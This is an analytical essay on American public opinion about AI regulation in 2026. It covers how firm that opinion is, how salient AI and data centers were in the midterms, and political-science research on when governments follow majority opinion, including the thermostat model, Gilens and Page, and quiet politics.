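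Most respondents found nearly every argument convincing. The opening argument for testing convinced 83%, and the reply that excessive caution would hurt innovation convinced 60%. At least 43% therefore found both convincing, which is the mixture Zaller described. In the end, 79% of respondents and 84% of Republicans favored the proposal. According to the University of Maryland's summary, 81% had favored it in March 2024.

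Some of that support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% of respondents rated the proposal above 5, so at least 9 of the 79 percentage points of support came from people who rated it 5 or lower. Among independents, who had heard least about AI, 63% were in favor. Steady overall support also can't rule out non-attitudes, because individual switches in opposite directions can cancel out. Only repeated interviews with the same people, like Converse's, would reveal that switching.

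One-sided arguments have moved opinion only slightly. TechNet's pollster asked respondents twice in the same interview about a single national policy, and between the two questions presented statements that nearly all favored one. Support rose from 71% to 75%. In an earlier round, TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), it rose from 71% to 76%. Both times, TechNet's headline used the figure from after the statements, but the original wording had already produced most of that support. These polls did not randomly assign respondents to different arguments, so they are only weak evidence of how persuasion would work in a campaign, where opponents would repeat their message for months.

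Voters have even less guidance from party cues, which matter a great deal in Zaller's theory because people pick up considerations from politicians they trust. The parties have not given clear cues on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild 2026) describes Democrats as lacking a common position and Republicans as holding more varied views than their president. It also reports a New York Times/Siena poll that had Republicans ahead on AI by 42% to 40%. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead. AP-NORC let people answer "neither", and that was the most common choice. Voters have evidently not decided which party would handle AI better.

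It is hard to tell whether opinion on AI became more partisan by late 2026. In an April 2025 survey by political scientists, 58% wanted strict government regulation and the parties agreed, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. By early 2026, Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But that question is partly about Trump's record, which gives Republicans a reason to be satisfied. On speed, the parties were 5 points apart (71% and 66%) in a late-May survey by YouGov (2026), but 22 points apart in AP-NORC's late-September survey.

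Trump campaigned against a slowdown in the weeks between the two polls, so Republicans may have followed him. But the pollsters used different samples and wording, and a 7-point gap on safety versus innovation in mid-September suggests that any shift was narrow. Democrats and Republicans differ sharply on the president's handling of AI, with 86% of Democrats disapproving against 18% of Republicans. They differ much less on the rules themselves, though a clear party fight over a particular bill could change that.

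### Deliberation as a test

A deliberative poll gives people time to think before they answer. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organizers poll a random sample, give them balanced materials, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. Average opinion often changes substantially, and on complex policy questions the parties sometimes move closer.

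South Korea used the method in 2017 to decide whether to finish two half-built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A public committee surveyed about 20,000 people and chose a panel from them, and 471 panelists completed the process. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that, among panelists who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57% at the start and 59% both after the study materials and after the three-day session. The undecided fell from more than a third of the panel to about 3%. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on stopping the reactors, but he accepted the result and construction resumed. The original majority was firm, even though a poll at the start would have shown no clear public view.

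Panels on AI have had less power. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council, it brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to advise on AI policy. Negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act. Meta paid for a deliberative poll of about 1,500 people in four countries in 2023, but the poll was about how chatbots should behave, and the answers went to the company.

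Taiwan's digital ministry came closest to using a panel to make law. In March 2024 it sent text messages inviting randomly chosen people to take part, and about 450 of them deliberated online about AI-generated fraud and disinformation. That summer the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with new duties for advertising platforms. Fake celebrity advertisements had already made the problem urgent, so it is hard to say how much the panel influenced the law. None of these exercises tested whether people would still support licensing frontier models, or a pause, after deliberating.

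Critics doubt that such panels measure public opinion at all, because people who give up a weekend to discuss policy may differ from those who don't. The Korean committee tried to address this by matching its panel to the larger survey on initial opinion as well as age and sex, which is more than most polls do. The Maryland survey is weaker on this point, since it drew on volunteers from online panels and had a response rate of 7.9%.

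Organizers also write the briefing and set the options. In the Maryland survey, for example, the briefing compared the tests to those for new drugs, and each argument for testing came before the argument against it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants can only choose from a fixed list, and that the result is what a hypothetical public would want if it had studied the matter. Review by experts from both sides improves the briefing but not the list of options.

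The objection that briefed panels represent a hypothetical public seems right for elections, because legislators answer to voters who have not read the briefing. It matters less for judging firmness, where the purpose is to learn whether people would keep their view if they knew more. AI simulations cannot yet replace real panels. When researchers built artificial citizens from the Korean panel's records, the simulations matched neither the real panel's starting opinions nor its later changes.

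### Which wishes hold up

Support for binding safety standards on AI is the firmest of these opinions. A majority still favors them when people can answer "not sure" and when the alternative is a ban. For AI that makes decisions about people's lives, a majority also favors them after hearing the case against. The view that AI is moving too fast is about as firm, though people can hold it without favoring a particular law. Stricter rules, even if they mean falling behind China, have majority support in some wordings and only a plurality in another. Opposition to blocking state laws is real but less firm, and perhaps a quarter to a third of people have no view. Support for bans on more powerful AI or on local data centers is the least firm, because many supporters switch to regulation when it is an option.

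## How much does AI count when people vote?

A voter can firmly want binding safety standards for AI and still choose her candidate because of gas prices. Salience is how much an issue matters to people, especially when they vote, as distinct from which side they take. Legislators who block a popular rule have little to fear if its supporters vote on other issues, so electoral pressure on AI policy depends heavily on salience.

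Polls from 2026 appear to contradict each other about how much AI counts when people vote. In Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* series, Americans name the country's most important problem in their own words. The category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", drew 1% in both August and September. In July, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to talk about. AI was not among the topics that 4% or more named (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of the people who voted in November.

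### What each kind of question measures

In open questions like Gallup's and Pew's, people name an issue without prompting. Their answers show what they think of first but leave out much else that they care about. In Gallup's September survey, for example, only 3% named health care and 1% named abortion.

The results also depend on how the pollster sorts the answers. Someone who says "my electric bill" because of a new data center nearby would probably be counted under the cost of living, not technology. Broad categories also rank higher than narrow ones. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked an open question in April, the top answer among Republicans was "Iran + Foreign Policy + War" at 32%, just ahead of the economy at 30%. Splitting that category could have put the economy first. Pollsters also choose how many answers to accept. Pew asked for one, while AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) let people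 name up to five priorities for the government.

When a poll lists issues to choose from, the list reminds people of ones they might have forgotten, but an issue that isn't listed can hardly show up in the results. In Rasmussen Reports' *Midterms 2026* (2026), 48% of likely voters said the economy would be the most important issue in their vote, 17% said immigration and 11% said health care. The reported results included issues chosen by as few as 1% of voters, such as energy policy, but not AI. Polls that ask for a single choice also hide second choices, so a voter who ranks AI just behind inflation looks the same in the results as one who never thinks about AI.

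Pollsters can also ask about each issue separately. Gallup asks how important an issue will be to people's vote for Congress and offers four answers, from "extremely important" to "not that important". This captures the second and third choices that lists miss, but it overstates salience because people can call everything important. The wording of the answers also affects the results a great deal. In October, Hartig (2026) reported in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that 84% of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote, while 50% called it "extremely important" in Gallup's survey that month.

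Importance ratings can also reflect how keen people are to vote. Saad (2026) found in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Democrats had also thought more about the election, so eagerness to vote may explain some of the importance they gave to any one issue.

Candidate-choice experiments measure how much AI policy affects people's choice of candidate without asking them how important the issue is. They work like Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, except that people choose between invented candidates, whose party, age and tax policy vary along with their position on AI. If candidates who favor mandatory testing of AI models win 52% of their contests and candidates who oppose it win 48%, then favoring testing rather than opposing it raises a candidate's win rate by 4 points on average. Respondents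 can't inflate that figure by calling every issue important.

These experiments tend to overstate salience in a different way, because they show every respondent the AI position, whereas many real voters never learn where their candidates stand on AI. They may also understate the effect that months of advertising could have. An average effect of 4 points could mean that the position sways many people slightly or a few people completely, and the difference matters a lot to a politician.

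Evidence of this kind on AI seems to be scarce. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents never had to give up a candidate they liked for other reasons, so their answers show what people want but not whether it would decide their vote.

### How 1% and "over half" can both be true

The table lists the three results alongside three others from October 2026. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites one of the other three, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) includes the remaining two. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) gives the comparison figure for "extremely important".

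| Question | AI item | AI result | Economy | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important problem, in own words (Gallup, Sept.) | Computers/technology | 1% | 31% | Gallup |
| One issue candidates should talk about, in own words (Pew, July) | AI | Under 4% | 29% | Daniller and colleagues |
| Most important issue facing the country (NBC News, Oct.) | AI data centers | 3% | – | Reason |
| "Extremely important" to vote (Gallup, Oct.) | Data center construction | 30% | 50% | EconoTimes, Khatib |
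| Among the most important issues in vote (AP-NORC, Oct.) | AI | 35% | 85% | EconoTimes |
| Major factor in vote (exit polls, Nov.) | AI data centers | Over half | – | CBS News |

The low figures come from asking people for their top issue, and the high ones from asking about AI or data centers by name and letting people call several issues important.

Other issues show the same pattern. Only 3% named health care in Gallup's open question in September, but half of registered voters called it extremely important to their vote in October. Similarly, 7% named the war in the Middle East in the open question, while 47% called the situation in Iran extremely important. A jump from 1% to 30% therefore looks fairly normal, especially since the two questions were about different things. The 1% named "Advancement of computers/technology", an abstract national problem, while the 30% were responding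 to a question about data centers, which may be built near their homes.

Timing explains less, because NBC's 3% comes from October, though anger about data centers may well have grown between July and November. When voters ranked issues on Election Day, they again put other issues first. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, which leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

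So data centers mattered to a great many voters, but were the top issue for very few. Calling them a "major factor" also doesn't necessarily mean they decided someone's vote. According to Reason, the exit-poll majority combines people who called data centers crucial with people who called them a major factor, and those who said "crucial" are the likeliest to have voted on the issue. Voters may also call something a factor when it only reinforced a choice they had already made.

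The exit polls offer a partial test of whether AI affects how people vote. Large majorities opposed having a data center in their community, and most of those opponents voted for Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, as CBS News reports, so few of them left their party over the issue. In Ohio's Senate race, opponents of local data centers voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, according to CBS News (2026). That is weak evidence that the issue changed votes, because a group that includes most of the electorate will usually favor the winner.

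Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, nevertheless argues that they shaped the election. Its best point is that voters worry about data centers mainly because of electricity prices, and a plurality in the NBC poll named the cost of living as their top concern. Some of the anger about data centers would then show up in polls as anger about prices. This seems plausible, but it also suggests that the anger is less about AI itself. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reports that inflation had been Americans' most important issue for four years and that concern about it reached a new high in October, so rising bills would have hurt the governing party even without data centers.

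### Which part of AI is salient

"AI" covers several subjects, and a government could satisfy voters on one of them without touching the others.

The best evidence that AI matters to voters concerns data centers and electricity bills. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac University, told EconoTimes that AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address. In Quinnipiac's late-September poll, 72% of adults opposed an AI data center in their community. Concern about AI's environmental impact had also grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). However, legislators can satisfy voters on these issues without making any AI model safer.

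Worry about jobs is rising but does not yet seem to dominate how people vote. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. Yet only 1% of Americans named unemployment or jobs as the country's most important problem in Gallup's September survey. If AI caused large layoffs, the influence of job worries on voting could change faster than any other part of the issue, though much of the pressure from voters might be for retraining.

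**Children.** Parents who worry about chatbots have a personal reason to vote on AI, but there is little evidence of how many do. "Children's needs" drew less than 1% in Gallup's open question, but that category is not about AI, so the result is weak evidence about concern over chatbots. Pressure from parents could help frontier safety somewhat if it led to laws requiring companies to test products before release, but not if it led only to age checks.

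People say that losing human control of AI matters, but they don't necessarily vote on it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% of adults called AI guardrails important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In AP-NORC's survey two weeks later, 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. The samples differ, but together they suggest that about half of adults consider guardrails important without treating AI as one of their main voting issues. The 35% also includes people who were thinking of jobs, data centers or other AI issues.

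Voters would put direct pressure on safety policy only if they cared about how companies test, secure and control their most capable models, and enough of them voted accordingly. The October and November polls in the table covered AI as a whole or data centers, so they didn't measure this.

Anger about data centers might still help AI safety policy indirectly. A member of Congress who learns that opposing AI companies is popular may be more willing to vote for mandatory testing. The anger could also hurt, if the same member votes for a limit on data centers instead and tells constituents that she has dealt with AI. The polls can't show which is more likely.

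### Before and after September 2026

Public attention to AI risk surged in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned about extinction. Gallup's open question is the most useful measure of whether AI then became more salient, because its wording stays the same from month to month.

Gallup (2026) shows no jump in the figure for computers and technology by September, though that month's survey may have come too early to show one. The figure was less than half a percent in every month from January to July except April, when it was 1%. It was 1% again in August, before the surge in attention, and in September. Gallup lists the September survey as starting on the first of the month, so many of the interviews may have taken place before the surge. Gallup interviews about 1,000 adults a month, so 1% is around ten people, and rounding alone could account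 for the change from July to August. With a sample this small, even a survey taken entirely after the surge could easily have missed a small rise.

The surveys that asked about AI by name are harder to use. AP-NORC's 35% and Gallup's 30% both date from October, and neither has an obvious earlier result from the same question, so they can't show whether salience rose in September. Workers' fear for their jobs and concern about the environment were already growing before September. AI was probably gaining salience gradually because of its effects on people's bills and jobs, and none of these polls can show how much the September warnings added.

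Politicians' beliefs about how much voters care about AI matter too, because legislators act on the votes they expect to lose. In April, before the surge, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% included AI or data centers, with almost no difference between the parties, while 93% included inflation. So at that point, few congressional offices expected voters to punish them over AI.

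American voters mostly wanted Congress to focus on issues other than AI. Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reports that those two issues were the priority for voters from both parties in October. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries, found that economic issues, work, politics and safety dominated people's answers to an open question. "Safety" there meant crime, conflict and physical security, not AI.

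### Does AI have an issue public?

An issue can influence politicians even if most people never vote on it. In the 1964 essay that described non-attitudes, Converse also observed that different controversies engage different groups of people, which he called issue publics. Members of an issue public hold real opinions on their subject, follow it, and may vote on it even when they know little about the rest of politics. Gun owners who vote only for candidates who oppose gun control are an example.

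Politicians may be unable to ignore an issue even if few people name it in an open-ended survey question. Suppose 200,000 people vote in a district and the incumbent is on course to win by 4,000 votes. If 140,000 of them favor mandatory testing of AI models but vote on other issues, she can block a testing bill without losing their votes. But if 2,500 of her supporters, or 1.25% of all voters, would switch to her opponent over the bill, blocking it would lose her the election, because each switch narrows her lead by two votes.

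The 1% in Gallup's survey doesn't prove that there is an issue public either, because it may include people who worry about social media or who think AI should advance faster, and some may never change their vote. An effective issue public needs members who know where candidates stand and are willing to vote against their own party. Most voters don't describe themselves that way. In Verasight's September 2025 survey of 1,000 adults, *Voter priorities before 2026*, about 58% said they usually consider several issues together.

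People living near proposed data centers are the most likely to form an issue public on AI. The projects would affect them locally, they know which officials will decide, and they can vote on them directly where they are on the ballot, as many did in November. The 3% in the NBC poll who ranked data centers first may belong to this group, although the poll did not show whether they would switch parties.

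There is less reason to think that frontier AI safety had an issue public by late 2026. Some people care about it intensely, but their number is unknown and they may be too spread out to decide many races. They could still influence close primaries, where voters can choose between candidates without abandoning their party.

### Voters need a choice between candidates

Even an issue people care about can't affect their choice of candidate if they see no difference between the candidates on it. In Pew's July survey, 22% of adults agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23% with the Republicans, and 51% with neither party. That 51% was the highest share for neither party on any of the 12 issues Daniller and colleagues covered, followed by 33% for the budget deficit.

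Some people who answered "neither" may have thought both parties too friendly to AI companies, while others may not have known what either party proposed. Either way, a voter who wanted stricter rules on frontier AI couldn't advance them just by choosing a party. She would have had to find out what her own candidates thought, which takes more effort than most people give to a single issue.

By November, Democrats had gained a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The figure deserves some caution because it comes from a Hart Research poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group. Still, Democrats had given voters positions to judge. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who won governorships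 in three states had included tough positions on data centers in their platforms.

The issue was harder to use in individual races. Operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggests this was because Republican candidates had also turned against data centers, leaving little contrast between the parties. Another possibility is that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to raise the issue. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, but Reason's fits the exit polls, in which voters of both parties opposed local data centers.

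Most voters had a much clearer choice to make about the president than about AI. In July, 42% of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump and 22% as a vote for him. Someone who voted against him because of prices also helped decide who would write AI law, but without telling the winners what it should contain.

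## When does public opinion change what governments do?

Voters who choose candidates based on prices can still influence AI policy, because politicians sometimes act on public opinion even when an issue decides few votes. Political scientists have tested how often this happens, using defense budgets, state laws and a set of nearly 1,800 poll questions. Almost none of this research is about AI, but it gives a fair idea of when governments do what people want.

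Researchers use two measures that can lead to opposite conclusions. Responsiveness is how much policy changes when opinion changes. Congruence is whether existing policy matches what most people want. Suppose support for a law ranges from 55% to 90% across the 50 states, and only states with more than 75% support pass it. Policy then responds strongly to opinion, but in many states the majority doesn't get its way.

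### The thermostat model

A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that the public behaves in much the same way toward government policy:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public would prefer and P is the level it has. R is the public's relative preference, or how much more or less policy it wants than it is getting. The model assumes only that some people want more than others and that the person in the middle can represent the public. People don't need to have an exact figure in mind.

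Many polls about AI regulation measure the gap between how much regulation people want and how much they think exists. The 72% of Americans who told YouGov in 2024 that they wanted more regulation didn't say how much would satisfy them. Support for "more regulation" should therefore fall after a government passes a strict law, even if nobody has changed their mind about how much they want. Opponents of the law could easily mistake that fall for a backlash.

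The other half of the model is the government's response. Wlezien describes it in words, but a simple equation captures the idea:

change in P = k × R

The response coefficient k is the share of the gap that government closes in each round. A round might be one annual budget or one two-year Congress.

An invented scale from 0 to 100 measures how strictly a government regulates frontier AI. The public wants 80 and the current rules amount to 16, so the gap, R, starts at 64. The table shows policy over five rounds for two governments, one that closes half the remaining gap each round (k = 0.5) and one that closes a fiftieth (k = 0.02).

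| Round | Policy, k = 0.5 | Gap, k = 0.5 | Policy, k = 0.02 | Gap, k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 64 | 16 | 64 |
| 1 | 48 | 32 | 17 | 63 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 19 | 61 |
| 3 | 72 | 8 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 76 | 4 | 21 | 59 |
| 5 | 78 | 2 | 22 | 58 |

With the high coefficient, policy nearly reaches what the public wants, and demand for more regulation fades. With the low coefficient, demand in round five is almost as strong as it was at the start, and closing half the gap between policy and what the public wants would take about 34 rounds, or nearly 70 years if each round is a two-year Congress.

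A low coefficient is even worse when the public keeps wanting stricter rules. Suppose the strictness people want rises by 4 points each round because AI systems keep getting more powerful. After five rounds, the gap still shrinks from 64 to about 10 if k is 0.5, but it grows to 77 if k is 0.02, even though the government tightens its rules every round.

### How salience affects the thermostat

Wlezien tested the public's half of the model on US federal budgets from 1977 to 1991. Nearly every year, a survey asked people whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defense and five social programs. He subtracted the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little" and compared changes in the result with changes in the money Congress appropriated.

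A 1% rise in defense appropriations lowered net support for more defense spending by 2.7 points. People also wanted more defense spending when their dislike of the Soviet Union grew, which changed the level of spending they preferred (P*) rather than the actual level (P). On social programs, they mostly reacted to total spending rather than to the budget for a particular program, and a 1% rise in the total lowered net support by 0.18 points. The model worked less well for crime, foreign aid and space exploration. Wlezien attributes this to Americans caring less about those subjects and so learning less about what Congress decides. The defense result comes from only 15 yearly changes, so its exact size is uncertain, but the contrast with the other subjects is large.

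People reacted to appropriations, which are decisions about spending, but not separately to the money the government then spent. This hardly matters for budgets, because governments usually spend what they appropriate. For AI it could matter a lot. Suppose a new law raises the real strictness of regulation from 16 to 30, but the publicity around it leads voters to believe it is now 80. They see no gap between the regulation they want and what they think they have, so they stop asking for more. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem, because their panel showed the command sent to a valve but not whether the valve had closed.

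Voters can only react to decisions they hear about. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and his co-author Stuart Soroka report that television and newspapers give a good signal of which way national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole picks it up, not just the best-informed people. The public gets no such signal about a technical rule that never makes the news.

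Low salience also weakens the government's half of the loop. A legislator who ignores a wide gap between policy and opinion loses few votes if few people base their vote on the subject. Her opponent has little reason to buy advertisements about it, and her party's leaders would rather use limited floor time on something voters will remember. If an industry opposes a rule the public wants, she may also lose donations by supporting it. R can therefore be very large while k is close to zero.

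Wlezien (1996), in *Dynamics of Representation*, examined whether government responds to public opinion on defense spending, where conditions for a response are unusually good, and found that budgets did follow opinion. But the response was far from complete. Americans' preferences on spending drifted in a conservative direction through the 1970s and in a liberal one through the 1980s. These drifts would not have lasted so long if policymakers had quickly adjusted spending to match.

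AI may not fit the thermostat model. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, by Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, applies the model to partisan issues, which make up most of what pollsters ask about. It uses different models for nonpartisan issues and for cultural shifts, in which opinion keeps moving one way over the long term. The American parties had taken few clear positions on AI by late 2026, so it is hard to say which model applies. If unease about AI resembles a cultural shift, a new law might do little to reduce demand for more laws.

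### Replacing politicians or frightening them

*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, MacKuen and Erikson, 1995) describes two routes by which public opinion changes policy. Voters can replace officeholders, or officeholders can change course because they expect voters to replace them if they don't, which the paper calls rational anticipation. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members where 45 support mandatory testing of AI models, voters could replace six opponents of testing with supporters, or six opponents could see the polls, worry about their seats and switch sides. A testing bill would get 51 votes either way, but in the second case nobody would have lost an election, so an observer might conclude that voters had no influence.

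The study found that the policy decisions of the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court all moved with public opinion, though to different degrees and by different routes. But it defined public opinion as how liberal or conservative the public was overall, and a government can follow that general mood closely while ignoring what people want on a single subject like AI.

Public opinion changes policy faster when politicians anticipate how voters will react, because they can act before the next election. But this only works if politicians expect voters to punish them, and in spring 2026 few congressional offices expected AI to matter much in the midterms.

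Voters can control AI policy by replacing officials only if they can see a difference between the candidates on AI, and most voters in 2026 could not. An election decided by inflation can still change AI policy, but the new policy would reflect the winners' own views and could move away from what the majority wants as easily as toward it.

### How often majorities get their way

In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips studied how well American states turn public opinion into law, using 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care, education and law enforcement. National polls interview too few people in small states, so Lax and Phillips estimated opinion in each state with a statistical model that combines national surveys with data on the state's population.

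Lax and Phillips found that policy was highly responsive to public opinion. States where a policy had more support were clearly more likely to have it, even after accounting for other influences. But policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, roughly what tossing a coin would achieve, which they called a democratic deficit. Public attention was one of the factors that reduced this deficit. On issues that got more attention, policy responded more to opinion and matched it more often.

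A later study, *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, found that the deficit persisted in newer data but had narrowed somewhat on seven prominent health and immigration policies. States were more likely to change a policy to match public opinion when the majority was large. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of AI safety rules, which large majorities favor, but the policies in the study had far more public attention than frontier AI does.

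Comparing states at a single point in time can't show that salience itself brings policy closer to public opinion. People may pay more attention to issues on which politicians are already competing for votes, and that competition could be the reason policy matches opinion more closely.

Matsusaka (2025) measured what voters in each district wanted by using referendum results rather than polls. In 23 states, citizens can collect signatures to force a public vote on a law that the legislature has passed. He compared the district results with 4,192 votes that legislators had cast on 33 such laws. In an earlier version with slightly less data, Matsusaka (2024) found that legislators had voted with their district's majority 66% of the time.

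That is more than half, but it covers only bills that reached a vote, passed, and angered enough people to force a referendum. A bill on AI testing that died in committee would not appear in the data. Popular proposals that an industry dislikes may fail most often this way, because no legislator has to vote against them in public.

### Whose opinion counts?

Even when policy matches majority opinion, that opinion may not be the cause. Rich and poor people often want the same things, so a government that listened only to the rich would still please most people much of the time. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to separate the two groups' influence using 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy.

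For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes (the 50th percentile) and among the affluent (the 90th percentile), and recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against the policy change. They then checked whether the change happened within four years. The table gives their regression coefficients. A higher number means a stronger link with policy change.

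| Whose preferences | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each seemed to matter when considered separately, but the link with middle-income opinion almost vanished when all three were considered together. When support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, with the others held constant, the chance of a policy change rose from 18% to 45%. The same rise among middle-income citizens made almost no difference. Journalists reported that the United States was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their result.

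Bashir (2015) argued that the method couldn't support such a strong conclusion because the two income groups' preferences were too similar. When two variables nearly always move together, a regression can't reliably separate their effects. Bashir simulated data with the same overlap, setting the middle group's true coefficient at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In over 20% of trials, the method still estimated the middle group's influence as essentially zero.

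He also counted how often each group got its way. Middle-income citizens and the rich were on opposite sides in only 185 cases, and the middle won 47% of them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* and also found that the rich won only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed. But a group can win without having influence. Middle-income citizens preferred the status quo more often in these disputes, so they could win simply because the government did nothing. In a debate with Wlezien reported by the Center for Political Studies, Page still argued that top earners are much more likely to see their preferences reflected in policy change.

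Peter Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that the policies middle-income people like most are typically also among those the rich like most, so policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened to middle-income people alone. Gilens disagreed in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, concluding that the affluent were twice as likely to see policies they strongly favored adopted. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. Those outcomes could still be important, since the two groups disagreed on issues including taxes, trade and the regulation of companies.

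In another test, Gilens looked only at proposals on which rich and poor differed by more than 10 points, and found no link between the preferences of the poor (the 10th percentile) and what the government did. The most recent reply, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026), shows how limiting the test to these proposals can hide a real link.

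An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose that among proposals the rich like more than the poor, the chance of adoption is 40% when 30% of the poor support them and 50% when 50% do. Among proposals the rich like less than the poor, the chance is 20% when 50% of the poor support them and 30% when 70% do. In both groups, greater support among the poor goes with a higher chance of adoption. But if an analyst pools the two groups in equal numbers, the chance of adoption falls from 40% to 35% to 30% as support among the poor rises from 30% to 50% to 70%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

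When Enns allowed for the two sets, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33 and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. He doesn't conclude that the two groups have equal influence, because in his simulations the corrected method showed both groups having an effect even when only one did. He thinks these data can't show whose preferences count.

*The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) looked at 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and also concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. It found that this influence depended heavily on party.

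The claim that ordinary Americans have no influence does not hold up in this dispute, though nobody has shown that they have as much as the rich. Enns also ran the analysis for the public as a whole instead of by income group, and found that public opinion and interest groups were both clearly linked to policy change. On a common scale, the coefficient was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The link between public opinion and policy is a correlation, and a factor he left out could explain part of it, but some public influence is more plausible than none.

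Two other findings matter more for AI than the argument about income. First, the status quo has a strong advantage. Bashir reports that when at least 80% of middle-income citizens favored a change, it happened 47% of the time, and that the affluent did little better, at 52%. Second, both sides of the dispute found that organized groups have influence. The income data provide little evidence about the power of billionaires or the largest companies, because the 90th percentile is a family with an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. On AI, the more important conflict is between a public that broadly agrees and companies that may disagree with it.

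### Quiet politics

Gilens's data cover proposals that a national pollster thought worth asking about, so they leave out most technical decisions. Pepper Culpepper studied such decisions in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), mainly the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules determine whether an outside buyer can take control of a company against its managers' wishes, so they matter a great deal to managers but interest few other people.

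Culpepper found that managers usually got the takeover rules they wanted, whichever party was in power. He attributes this to the issue's low salience with voters. Politicians who expect no votes from a subject have little reason to learn about it, so they defer to the people who know it best, who work for the companies. Managers sit on the committees that draft the rules. Reporters also rely on managers for explanations, which gives business a large influence on how the press describes the issue.

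This advantage shrinks when the public starts paying attention. Executive pay is nearly as technical as takeover law, but many voters have strong feelings about it. A politician can then win support by defying companies, and has a reason to find her own experts. Companies still have money and lobbyists, but they can no longer count on politicians to defer to them, and they sometimes lose.

Culpepper's argument fits the thermostat model well. Public attention raises k. While an issue gets little attention, k is close to zero and policy follows whatever the companies and their regulators agree on.

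A few case studies can't show how often this happens. Companies may also win in public, for example by warning that a rule will drive investment abroad, and governments worried about jobs may listen however angry voters are. Groups that are losing in private also have a strong reason to go to the newspapers, so some of the defeats that business suffers on widely covered issues may come from the strength of opponents who also attracted the coverage. Even so, the argument is consistent with what Lax and Phillips found about salience using very different evidence.

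### Popular rules, little attention and a rich industry

In late 2026, large majorities supported safety rules for frontier AI, but the issue decided few votes, and the rules affected companies with plenty of money and most of the technical expertise. These findings predict that governments will mostly do nothing on such an issue. The 47% success rate for very popular changes probably overstates the chances of AI safety rules, because it includes many issues that voters followed closely and many that no powerful industry opposed.

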